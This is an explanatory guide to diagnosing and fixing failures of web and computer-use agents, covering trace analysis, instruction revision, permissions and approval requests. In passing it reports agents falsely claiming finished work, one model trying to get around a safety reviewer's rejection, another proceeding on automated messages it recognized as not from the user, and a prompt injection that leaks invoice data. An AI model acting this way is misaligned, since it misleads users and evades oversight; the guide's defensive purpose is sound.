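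AgentRx did worse here than Qwen3-235B alone, despite the large improvement in its developers' tests. Barke and colleagues ran it mainly with GPT-5, whereas Qi and colleagues used Qwen. The labels may also differ in which step they count as the error. In one Who&When run, the agents recovered from the labeled error by switching from the web browser to a file reader. The run became unrecoverable only when an agent invented a file path. The invented path is the critical step under Barke and colleagues' definition, but a system that picked it would be marked wrong under the original label.

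Little of this evidence involves operating websites. The 486 runs that Qi and colleagues annotated themselves are all either programming or customer service through software tools. Of the 869 test runs, only the 50 from WebShop take place in an online shop, and another 233 answer research questions that may involve web pages. TrajDebug came first on five of the seven data sets but not on WebShop, where Gemini 3.1 Pro found three more of the 50 critical steps than TrajDebug did. In *AgentRx*, 44 of the 170 runs are open-ended web and file tasks. Misinterpreted tool output caused 34% of those failures, and safety rules or access restrictions blocked the agent in another 20%.

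*CUADebug* is closer to browser work because its agents operated a desktop from screenshots. Its debugging agent inspects selected steps one at a time instead of reading the whole trace. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the debugger, it found the exact step that caused the failure in 29.2% of 144 failed Claude runs, compared with 20.8% when the same model read the whole trace at once. It came within two steps in 47.9% of the runs, which would still save a developer much of the reading.

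A rough diagnosis can also help an agent recover. Zhang and colleagues restarted the 144 runs just before the faulty step. The agent completed 13.9% of the tasks with only the earlier history, 28.5% with the debugger's diagnosis and choice of restarting point, and 31.9% with a person's diagnosis. The researchers caution that the prompts also differed in format. Even with a person's diagnosis, the agent failed about two-thirds of the tasks again, so a single bad step was often not its only problem.

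Experiments without a control can make a diagnosis look more useful than it is. Qi and colleagues had GLM-5.1 retry failed customer-service and programming tasks with feedback from TrajDebug, and its average success rate rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. With feedback from a simple prompt to find the error, it rose to 87.3%. They did not test retries without feedback, so some of both gains may come from the second attempt itself.

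All of these studies used models from before July 2026, and newer models may locate errors more accurately. For now, a developer should treat the step a model picks as a place to start reading the trace.

### Patterns across many traces

Some causes are hard to recognize in a single run. If an agent wrongly refunds one jacket to store credit, the developer may take it for an isolated mistake. After checking 300 returns, the developer may find that nearly all such errors involve orders paid for with two cards.

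*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath et al., 2026) describes a system that looks for patterns across many traces. Several "scout" models each read a sample of traces, typically 50 to 200, and propose hypotheses. An "investigator" model then tests one hypothesis on all or a large part of the collection, comparing groups such as failed and successful runs. It labels the hypothesis confirmed, refuted or inconclusive, and the system's report includes only confirmed hypotheses.

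One agent could use Python to answer difficult exam questions. In 94 of the 112 wrong answers that used Python, the code ran without an error but implemented the wrong mathematical model. The agent cross-checked its work in 19 runs but never caught the mistake, because it checked the calculation and not the model behind it.

A language model asked to find patterns may invent them, so the system requires an investigator to support each finding with exact quotations and the identifiers of the traces they come from. The investigator must also save a list of the affected traces so that a developer can check the reported frequency. The traces have short identifiers because models tend to miscopy long ones. Investigators must not generalize from a comparison of fewer than 20 traces.

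Comparing failed runs with successful ones matters most. If 80% of failed returns include a click on "Continue" before the page has loaded, but 80% of successful returns do too, the early click doesn't explain the failures. A difference between the two groups may still be a coincidence when the system tests dozens of hypotheses, so a developer should confirm an important pattern on new traces.

To test whether the reports help people, Manglik and colleagues gave twelve software engineers 90 minutes to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets. The original agent passed 27.0% of the test tasks. Engineers who used reports from Insights Generator raised this to an average of 57.4%, compared with 43.2% for those who used reports from a simpler system. Every engineer had a report, so the study does not show how much they could have improved the agent without one. In a separate experiment without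 people, a coding agent improved a spreadsheet agent whose initial pass rate was between 41% and 44%. The pass rate rose to 78% when the coding agent saw neither traces nor reports and to 84% when it had Insights Generator's reports, so much of the improvement did not depend on analyzing traces.

The results were weaker on long, harder tasks in law, banking and consulting. Engineers with Insights Generator's reports raised the score from 19.4% to 20.5%, while those with the simpler reports lowered it to 18.4%. When experts rated individual findings from the spreadsheet runs, Insights Generator scored almost the same as the simpler system overall and slightly lower on correctness. Its safeguards make findings easier to check, but the ratings do not show that the safeguards make findings more accurate.

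Each analysis of the spreadsheet and exam traces cost about $44 and took 48 minutes. None of the traces came from agents operating websites. The spreadsheet and exam collections had only one trace per task, so they could not show why an agent succeeds at a task on one run and fails on the next.

### Pausing an agent while it runs

A developer can also investigate a failure as it happens. AgentStepper (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) is a debugger that can pause a coding agent before and after each call to the model or a tool. During a pause, the developer can edit the prompt, the model's response, the tool call or its result, and then let the agent continue. The debugger also summarizes each event in a sentence and shows every change the agent has made to the code. Adding it to three existing agents required changing about 40 lines of code in each.

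Twelve students and doctoral candidates in computer science tried to understand one recorded run and find a bug in each of two others. Half used the debugger and half read ordinary logs.

| | Ordinary logs | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Score for understanding a run | 64% | 67% |
| Bugs found | 2 of 12 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Frustration (out of 7) | 5.4 | 2.4 |

The debugger barely improved participants' understanding of the run, but those who used it found more bugs. The study had few participants, so the size of that advantage is uncertain. They all worked with recordings, so the study did not test pausing or live editing.

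Both bugs were in the software around the model. In one case, a tool reported success although it had not changed the code, much as a website might display "Saved" without saving anything. Participants with the debugger could see that the expected change was missing. A debugger for browser agents would need a similar view of the site's records before and after each action. Pausing would be harder on a live website, where a login might expire or an item might sell out while the developer was reading.

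## Revising instructions and testing the change

Once a developer knows why a run failed, the easiest fix is often to reword the agent's standing instructions, the text that the harness sends to the model with every user's request. Rewording needs no new code, but it affects every task, including those that already work.

### The revision cycle

1. Run each test task several times from the same starting state, and save the traces and the final site state.
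2. Diagnose the failures, and set aside any that come from the harness, the website or a faulty checker.
3. Change one instruction. If a developer changes two at once, a helpful change can hide a harmful one.
4. Rerun the tasks that failed and the tasks that worked, as many times as before.
5. Keep the change if it fixes clearly more tasks than it breaks and none of the new failures is serious. Otherwise, restore the old wording.

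Rerunning only the tasks that failed makes useless changes look helpful. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 40 tasks on any run, and a task counts as solved only if the agent passes it three times out of three. On average, five tasks will count as solved. If the developer then makes a change that has no effect and reruns only the other 35, about four of them will now count as solved. Rerunning the original five as well removes this apparent gain, because about four of them will now fail.

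### An illustration: the duplicate order

In this invented example, a shop gives its agent the instruction "Cancel the customer's duplicate order" and tests it on a copy of the shop's website. After each round of tests, the developer reads the traces and adds to the instruction.

| Version | What went wrong before | Words added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent wrote "the duplicates are orders 1041 and 1042" and canceled both | "The customer placed the same order twice by mistake. Cancel the later one, so that exactly one copy remains active." |
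| 2 | The agent canceled a second jacket that the customer was sending to a friend | "Orders are duplicates only if they have the same items, sizes and address, and the customer placed them within an hour. If no pair or several pairs fit, or the later order has shipped, change nothing and report what you found." |
| 3 | The page displayed "Cancellation requested" and the agent reported success, but the shop still listed both orders as active | "Then reload the order list. Report success only if the later order is canceled and the earlier one is active. Otherwise, do not cancel again. Report both order numbers and their status." |

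Version 1 adds a success criterion, version 2 adds the exceptions and a rule for when to stop, and version 3 adds a final check. A developer can learn from the traces that the agent needs a definition of a duplicate, but someone who knows the shop has to choose the one-hour limit.

Version 2 could also break a task that worked before. If one order gives the address as "12 Elm Street" and its duplicate gives "12 Elm St.", the agent may treat the addresses as different and stop. The developer will notice the problem only by rerunning the ordinary cases that version 1 handled correctly.

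### Evidence from repeated runs

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested whether clearer instructions and several other changes make an agent more consistent. They used OSWorld's desktop tasks, so their results apply to websites only indirectly. They ran Agent S3 with GPT-5 ten times on each task. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once (pass@10) but only about 36% all ten times (pass^10). On about 42% of the tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

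Randomness is an obvious possible cause, because a language model normally picks each word partly by chance. To remove this randomness, the researchers made three smaller open models always pick the most likely word. In another test, they also gave the agent the same written plan on every run. They ran each task three times, and the table shows the share of tasks solved all three times.

| pass^3 | Usual settings | No random choice of words | Same, with a fixed plan |
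|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.222 | 0.166 | 0.219 |
| OpenCUA | 0.125 | 0.180 | 0.188 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 0.152 | 0.205 | 0.169 |

Removing the randomness helped two models and hurt the third, and none became fully consistent. UI-TARS passed 29.0% of single runs but solved only 20.5% of the tasks all three times, presumably because the computer does not behave identically on every run.

The researchers also varied the desktop's wallpaper, cursor size, icons, dock position and time zone, without changing the tasks themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 0.612 to 0.557 and GPT-5's from 0.454 to 0.416, while Kimi K2.5's barely moved. Only Claude's drop was too large to attribute to chance. A developer who always tests on an identical copy of a website may therefore overestimate how reliable the agent will be after a redesign.

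Unclear instructions had a larger effect. In one task, the user asked the agent to "Make Times New Roman the default Font." GPT-5 changed the default for the open document, but the checker tested whether it had changed the default for all future documents. The researchers had a model rewrite every instruction to state what the checker required. In separate tests, they kept the original instructions but let the agent retry up to five times after a failure, telling it either only that it had failed or also what was wrong.

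| pass^3 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.454 | 0.612 | 0.357 |
| Clarified instructions | 0.576 | 0.673 | 0.382 |
| Retries, told only that it failed | 0.557 | 0.668 | 0.496 |
| Retries with targeted feedback | 0.632 | 0.706 | 0.634 |

For GPT-5 and Claude, one attempt with a clear instruction worked slightly better than several attempts with an unclear one. Kimi gained much more from retries.

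These gains are probably larger than a developer could expect in practice. The model that wrote the clarifications had access to the scoring script, which specified exactly what the checker would accept. In one task, the user wanted the addresses of five self-service machines, but a faulty script accepted only three entries. The clarified instruction matched the script by asking for three, so the agent went from failing all three runs to passing all three. The researchers corrected 25 of the 361 clarified instructions by hand. Twenty had become impossible, and five had become too easy, including one that contained the web address the agent was supposed to find.

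The retries depended on knowing that the agent had failed, and the targeted feedback also drew on the checker's requirements. A shop often has no such signal, since agents tend to report failed work as finished. *PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a checker's feedback helps. Its method finds the earliest step that later evidence contradicts, rewrites the plan from there, and accepts the new version only if it appears better. On shopping-planning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 55.8% when it had to judge for itself which requirements it had missed, and 98.3% when the benchmark's checker listed them.

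Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tried giving the agent advice from its own earlier runs. A model compared the successful and failed attempts at a task, then wrote lists of what to do and what to avoid, and a step-by-step plan. It refined the advice after another set of runs.

| pass^3 | Clarified instructions | With a plan from earlier runs | After refining the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.576 | 0.618 | 0.651 |
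| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.673 | 0.632 | 0.662 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.382 | 0.435 | 0.424 |

The plans helped GPT-5 but not Claude. The researchers suspect that the model writing the advice missed part of what Claude did, because Claude often worked by running code, whose effects do not appear in screenshots. A developer who switches models should therefore test old instructions again. Each plan was used on the same task it came from, so these results do not show that the plans help with new tasks.

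### Counting repairs and regressions

An average score can rise while some tasks get worse. To compare two versions of an instruction, the developer can count b, the tasks that the new version fixed, and c, the tasks that it broke. Tasks whose result stayed the same do not count. McNemar's test, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used with "solved" meaning success on every run, then gives

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

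If a revision fixes 15 tasks and breaks 5, this is

(15 − 5)² / (15 + 5) = 100 / 20 = 5.0

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03. In other words, if the revision made no real difference, an imbalance at least this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time. A revision that fixes 30 tasks and breaks 20 has the same net gain of ten, but its result is only 2.0 (p about 0.16), which is weak evidence of any improvement.

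The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation is better when few tasks change. For 15 and 5, the exact p-value is about 0.04. A revision that breaks nothing must still fix at least six tasks to get an exact p-value below 0.05, so a set of ten test tasks will rarely be enough to show that a revision helps. About one in twenty revisions that do nothing can be expected to produce a p-value below 0.05 by chance, so a promising result needs to be checked with new runs.

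A low p-value alone does not justify keeping a change. If one of the five broken tasks now ends with the agent canceling the wrong customer's order, the developer should reject the revision even though it repaired 15 tasks.

Rerunning tasks is a more reliable way to find out which ones a revision breaks than asking a model to predict them. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model revise the software around a coding agent over ten rounds. With each edit, the model listed the tasks it expected to fix and those it might break. It correctly predicted 51% of the tasks that improved but only 11% of those that got worse.

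### Letting a model revise the instructions

A model can carry out much of the revision cycle by itself. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that later studies have extended or used for comparison. It needs a set of training tasks, a separate set of validation tasks, and a scoring program that can explain its scores in words. Each round has four steps:

1. The software picks one of the instructions it has saved so far and runs the agent with it on a small batch of training tasks.
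2. A model reads the traces, scores and explanations, decides what in the instruction led to the failures, and rewrites it.
3. The agent runs the same batch with the new instruction. If the score does not rise, the software discards the revision.
4. Otherwise, the software saves the revision and scores it on the validation tasks.

When the budget runs out, the software returns the instruction with the best average on the validation tasks. Until then, it also keeps instructions that are the best on some individual tasks and sometimes builds on those instead, since one of them may contain a useful rule that the instruction with the best average lacks.

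On six kinds of task, such as math and question answering, GEPA beat a common form of reinforcement learning by 6% on average and used up to 35 times fewer runs. None of these tasks involved operating a website, but two later studies tested GEPA on WebArena's self-hosted sites, one comparing it with a separate system and the other with an extension of GEPA.

Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes*, argue that revising an instruction after every failure produces brittle rules. Their system, STRACE, groups similar failures, keeps a few typical traces from each group, and removes the steps that did not influence the failure. A model then writes general rules from what remains.

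*GEPA-Curator* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a "curator" model that chooses which tasks to learn from. The curator reads each task's history and skips tasks that the agent already solves reliably, that are impossible, or that the judge grades inconsistently. When the agent fails a task, the curator can supply an earlier success for comparison.

| WebArena tasks passed (%) | Agent's model | Original instruction | GEPA | New method |
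|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 10.8 | 16.5 | 23.7 |
| Yu and colleagues, revised by Gemini 3.1 Pro | gpt-oss-120b | 72.4 | 78.7 | 82.1 |
| Yu and colleagues, revised by Claude Opus 5 | gpt-oss-120b | 73.1 | 79.5 | 84.5 |

The two studies used different tasks, so their scores cannot be compared. The first study is also small. Its percentages imply a test set of 139 tasks, of which STRACE completed ten more than GEPA. Both studies report average success rates, which do not show whether the agent became more consistent on individual tasks.

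For the four sites in the second study, a full set of revisions cost about $594 with GEPA and $777 with a cheaper variant of the curator. When the researchers stopped that variant before its cost exceeded GEPA's, it still did better than GEPA on three sites and 0.8 points worse on the fourth.

Yu and colleagues also traced how a harmful revision was accepted. Two GitLab tasks were nearly impossible because they did not name the project or group the agent should open. After the agent failed them, the model added a rule to search exhaustively, starting with the user's own projects. Another task was to find a guide to web accessibility standards. The agent had previously found it in five actions because the right project was visible on the first page. Under the new rule, it searched the user's own projects and several other parts of the site, and used all 30 of its actions without finding the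 guide. The software kept the rule because the number of tasks passed in the batch rose from eight to nine.

In the same experiments, the model wrote a rule that scored well with the judge. The rule told the agent to "perform a plausible generic action" when a task did not specify a target, where the agent should have asked. In one task, the agent was supposed to copy a code repository, but it only looked up the command and then claimed to have made the copy. The judge passed it. An automatic revision can therefore increase false completion while the measured success rate goes up. A person who read the new rule would probably have rejected it, and Chang and colleagues recommend such a review before anyone uses a revised instruction for high-stakes work.

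### Overfitting to the test tasks

An instruction overfits when it improves results on the tasks used to write it but not on new ones, which for a browser agent may be on a new website. Yu and colleagues tested on tasks that the revising model had not seen, but these came from the same site as the training tasks. A rule about where GitLab puts its file search would raise the score on such a test but wouldn't help on a shopping site. A developer whose agent will visit many online shops should exclude some of them from the revision process and use them only for the final test.

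Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, did the equivalent for an agent that writes reports with citations. They used GEPA with 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks, then tested the revised instructions on 500 tasks about topics that appeared in neither set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score rose by 0.202 on the validation tasks but by only 0.079 on the new topics. The revision improved results on 287 of the 500 tasks and worsened them on 147.

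Nearly half of the winning text was memorized answers to the training questions, but these did not explain the gap because they did not help even on those questions. The researchers attribute the gap to selection. With only 24 validation tasks and an inconsistent judge, the top-scoring version wins partly by luck. They recommend repeating the process from different random starting points. Their three repetitions all produced gains on new topics, averaging 0.107.

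The kind of feedback also mattered. The revised instructions improved results on new topics when the revising model received separate scores for each aspect of a citation, such as whether the source supported the claim, but did worse there than the original instructions when it received only one overall score. For the duplicate order, "canceled the right order but did not reload the list" is similarly more useful feedback than "failed."

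Several newer systems try to prevent overfitting with rules for the revising model. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) bars the model from putting test questions or answers in the instruction and requires it to sort the failures by type of reasoning error before writing anything. *DUET* (2026), which revises an agent for Excel, prohibits any rule that depends on a particular sheet name, cell or value.

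### Instructions that grow until they conflict

If a developer adds a rule after every failure, the instruction keeps getting longer. In the experiment by Lumer and colleagues, it grew from about 1,070 words to 3,610 in the winning version. Two later versions passed 4,000 words, and both scored lower.

Systems for automatic revision differ on whether to remove old rules. *SAGE* (2026) tells the revising model to keep every existing rule, although it also warns against bloat. On a financial-text task, its instructions grew to about 12,000 tokens and worked poorly on new examples. On another benchmark, where it found a more specific cause, its final instructions were the shortest of the methods compared. DUET tells the model to generalize or replace rules rather than append them. However, removing a rule can break a task that depends on it. *SePO* (2026) guards against this by rejecting any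 revision that scores below the version it came from.

Long instructions can also contradict themselves. Suppose that after several unfinished cancellations, the developer adds "Always complete the cancellation before you report back." This conflicts with version 2 of the duplicate-order instruction, which tells the agent to change nothing if several pairs fit. The agent may follow one rule on one run and the other on the next. The developer should merge the two rules or state which has priority.

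*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes agents that revise instructions and keep notes on such conflicts. One of them, working on competition math, noted that specialized advice helped on training problems but hurt on validation problems, and it began to simplify its instructions. Its final version solved 52.0% of 150 test problems, compared with 49.3% for the version with the best validation score. This four-problem difference may be due to chance.

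### Repairs that belong in code or permissions

Many failures don't call for new instructions. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* sorted 102 failed runs of a GPT-5.5 agent by their main cause. In 32 runs, the agent scrolled back and forth without making progress. Another 12 involved repeated actions, repeated searches or navigation loops, and in nine the agent requested an action in an invalid format. A harness can detect all of these failures, which make up just over half of the total, although stopping a loop does not by itself complete the task. Clearer instructions seem more likely to help in the 13 runs where the agent answered too early, though a completion gate may work better.

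Other failures have causes outside the agent. *WebNavigator* (2026) found that 19.8% of its agent's failures on WebArena came from faulty answer keys or unexpected behavior by the test sites. If a developer rewrites the instruction to fix these failures, the agent will be working around faults that may exist only in the test.

Lin and colleagues compared changes to instructions with changes to other parts of a coding agent. The original agent passed 69.7% of 89 command-line tasks, and the fully revised one passed 77.0%. The researchers then added each revised part to the original agent separately.

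| Part added to the original agent | Tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 69.7 |
| Stored lessons from earlier runs | 75.3 |
| New tools | 73.0 |
| Code that checks and controls the run | 71.9 |
| Revised standing instructions | 67.4 |

The drop with the revised instructions is about two tasks, too small to show that the instructions did harm. But they did not help by themselves, and some of their rules depended on the new tools and checks. The added code includes a check that runs when the agent tries to finish, similar to the completion gates for desktop agents.

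A written prohibition is weaker than a technical limit, since most of the unwanted behavior in BLIND-ACT persisted even with explicit cautionary prompts. If a shop never wants its agent to cancel an order that has shipped, the harness should block that action regardless of the instructions. Code could also compare two orders by their product numbers and stored address records, so that writing "Street" or "St." would not affect the result, and block a second cancellation for the same pair.

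## Approvals, permissions and reversible actions

A shop can block its agent from canceling shipped orders, but the agent can still cancel the wrong unshipped order. How much harm a mistake does depends on which sites and accounts the agent can reach, which actions it may take alone, which need a person's approval, which the software blocks, and which someone can undo.

### Sites, accounts and passwords

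In Claude in Chrome, an organization's administrator can restrict the agent to an approved list of sites or block particular ones. Anthropic blocks adult sites and sites with pirated content, and the agent asks for permission before it opens a financial site. Anthropic acknowledges that it has probably missed some sites in these categories, so for a narrow job, a list of permitted sites is safer than a list of forbidden ones. A returns agent, for example, may need only the shop's order pages and the courier's tracking page. Permitted pages still carry some risk, because a customer's message on an order page can contain a prompt injection.

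If the user has logged in to email, a bank and several shops, an agent in the same browser can act in all of them. Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. The profile keeps its own logins, so an agent that opened the bank's site would see only a login page, and private pages stay out of its screenshots.

The shop can also limit what the agent's account is allowed to do. For example, it could give the agent a staff account that can issue refunds of up to $100 but cannot change addresses or delete records. The shop's server enforces these limits, so they hold even if the model makes a mistake or follows instructions on a web page. The agent could still refund the wrong jacket. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, several participants described agents that did more than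 requested while staying inside the permitted workspace.

An agent can also use an account without having access to its password. With 1Password for Claude, the password manager fills in the login itself. The password and any one-time code never enter the model's context, so a prompt injection cannot make the model reveal them. Once logged in, the agent can still do anything the account permits, so this protection works best with an account that has few permissions.

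For purchases, a payment card with a low limit caps the loss. The limit should apply to total spending per day or per task as well as to each purchase, because an agent limited to $100 per purchase could still place ten orders of $90.

### Which actions the agent may take alone

When OpenAI wrote the rules for Operator, it sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. The returns agent might have rules like these:

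| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search for an order and read it | Alone | Nothing changes |
| Fill in the return form | Alone | Closing the tab discards it |
| Submit the return or email the customer | Ask first | Other people will act on it |
| Delete a customer's account | Blocked | Nobody can restore it |

The rule for forms should account for sites that save each field as the agent types. Typing personal details into such a form discloses them before anyone presses Submit.

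The company that trains the model may set some rules, and the developer can add others. OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to follow both its own policy for high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that the developer writes and can change without retraining the model.

Some products rely on the model to refuse forbidden actions. Operator refused 94% of a set of high-risk tasks, such as bank transactions. An upgraded version based on the o3 model refused 98% of high-stakes financial tasks, but its successor, ChatGPT agent, refused only 89%. Because refusals depend on the model, a new model can weaken the protection even if nobody changes the rules. A block in the harness or on the server stays in place when the model changes.

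An agent may look for a way around a block. In the coding tool Codex, a second model can reject a risky command and tell the agent not to try anything similar. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around such a rejection in 5% of runs, usually by repeating nearly the same command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. If the shop wants no accounts deleted, it should remove the permission to delete them from the agent's login, because hiding the Delete button may leave another page where the agent can delete accounts.

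### How often agents ask

Before releasing Operator in January 2025, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order.

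OpenAI then trained the model to ask before actions of this kind. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, the model asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that needed it. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. The two figures are close, and if OpenAI derived the second from the first, it assumed that users would catch every mistake when asked.

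In May 2025, OpenAI reported that the upgraded Operator asked for approval in 94% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives 91.0% for ChatGPT agent that July, but it also remeasured the upgraded Operator at 92.1%, so most of the apparent decline came from a change in the test. OpenAI thinks 91.0% is an underestimate because the test counted many correct runs as failures. For the most serious actions, ChatGPT agent asked 100% of the time before financial transactions and changes to sharing permissions, and 99.9% of the time before high-stakes messages.

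The GPT-5.6 card from July 2026 reports scores in three categories:

| Confirmation score | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The card does not define the score or give the number of test cases, so a difference of 0.02 may mean little. The general score has stayed at about 0.94 while the models improved in other ways. If the score is the chance that the agent asks when it should, and each case is independent, an agent with a score of 0.94 that should ask about ten actions in a task has only a 54% chance of asking about all of them.

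The GPT-6 Astra card reports rates of unwanted outcomes, which are closer to what a user cares about. The written confirmation policy cut GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of unauthorized transactions from 33.5% to 5.3%, and cut GPT-5.6 Sol's by about as much.

Recall does not count unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. It also doesn't measure whether the agent waits for a real answer. In simulated cybersecurity challenges run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra often (81%) tried to ask the user for permission, but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some cases, its reasoning showed it had recognized them as automated. The harness should therefore block the action until the user presses a button that the model cannot press.

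An agent also cannot ask the user about a choice if it does not realize there is one. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPT-4o agent that had to subscribe to a content creator. A misleading checkbox made it believe that subscribing required consent to personalized advertising, so it gave the user's consent without asking.

### What the request tells the person

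If an agent asks only "Submit the return?", the shopper can't tell that the refund will go to store credit. "Return one blue jacket and refund $80 to store credit" includes that detail, but the shopper still has to remember asking for a refund to the card to notice the mistake.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much such details help. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. An injected note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into "report.csv", and the agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

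Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved (%) | Safe requests approved (%) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
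| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

The summary for the invoice request stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor, but not whether this broke the user's rule. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The further gain from the summary is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The summary made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. In those cases, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with or without it.

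The volunteers saw correct summaries, but a real system has to produce correct summaries itself. Hossain and colleagues' monitor, which tracks where the contents of each file came from, detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a person would get no useful warning about the rest.

If an agent asks for confirmation before 93% of unsafe actions (its recall) and the person rejects 45% of those requests, as with the short description, confirmations stop about 42% of unsafe actions. With the consequence summary, they stop about 70%. These estimates are rough because the scenarios were difficult and came from office work.

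Approval requests in products are often closer to the short description. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most requests show a raw one-line command. Products keep their most informative displays, such as a before-and-after comparison of an edited file, for less frequent approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. The approval request did not show what the command would do to the files in 31 of them, and the user had turned on automatic approval in 80.

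An approval should also cover only what the person saw. If the price rises from $80 to $95 between the request and the click, the harness should require a new approval.

The timing of an approval request also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) proposes checking when the check takes less time than it is expected to save. For example, if there is a 10% chance that the agent has already made a mistake, and continuing would waste five minutes, checking now saves 30 seconds on average, so a ten-second check is worthwhile. In a study with 48 participants, requests timed by a model of this kind cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. For an action that can't be undone, the potential harm matters more than the time.

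### Whether people read the requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are for routine, safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users approve without reading. They reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans than to commands, although they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

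To test attention directly, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The number of requests may not explain all of that decline, because testers who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner.

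Anthropic's testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did better, rejecting 45% of unsafe requests even with the short description. But half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to everyday use.

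Smaller studies have similar findings. Only three of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reported reading permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines instead of growing trust. Software that learns from past approvals could therefore grant permissions the user never really considered.

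Watching the agent work does not guarantee attention either. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed defects that caused a visible failure, but often missed those that passed the available checks, while remaining highly confident. In interviews before the experiment, one person said they checked an AI system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to do a good job. The same kind of hidden defect can occur with browser agents when a page displays "Saved" but the server has stored nothing.

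Tang and colleagues had people supervise an agent on manipulative web pages. Supervision helped the agent avoid more of the manipulation, but the supervisors' attention narrowed and their mental load increased. On sensitive sites such as email, Operator and ChatGPT agent had a "watch mode" that paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page. This kept the user at the screen, but the user could still miss an error such as a wrong recipient.

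Experienced users often stop approving individual actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of how people use its coding agent, in which new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. The share exceeds 40% once users reach about 750 sessions, according to Blockchain News. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

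Users may have moved from approving every action to watching for trouble. However, an agent that doesn't stop for approval probably does more in each turn, which gives the user more to interrupt. The agent also stops to ask, and on the most complex tasks it does so more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to CFA UK's summary of the study.

### Automatic checks in place of routine requests

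If people approve almost every request, a program might review them better. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that replaces most permission requests. Actions that only read information and edits inside the user's project skip the check. For other actions, a model quickly decides whether to allow or block them, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, it reviews the action again with written reasoning, which clears most false alarms.

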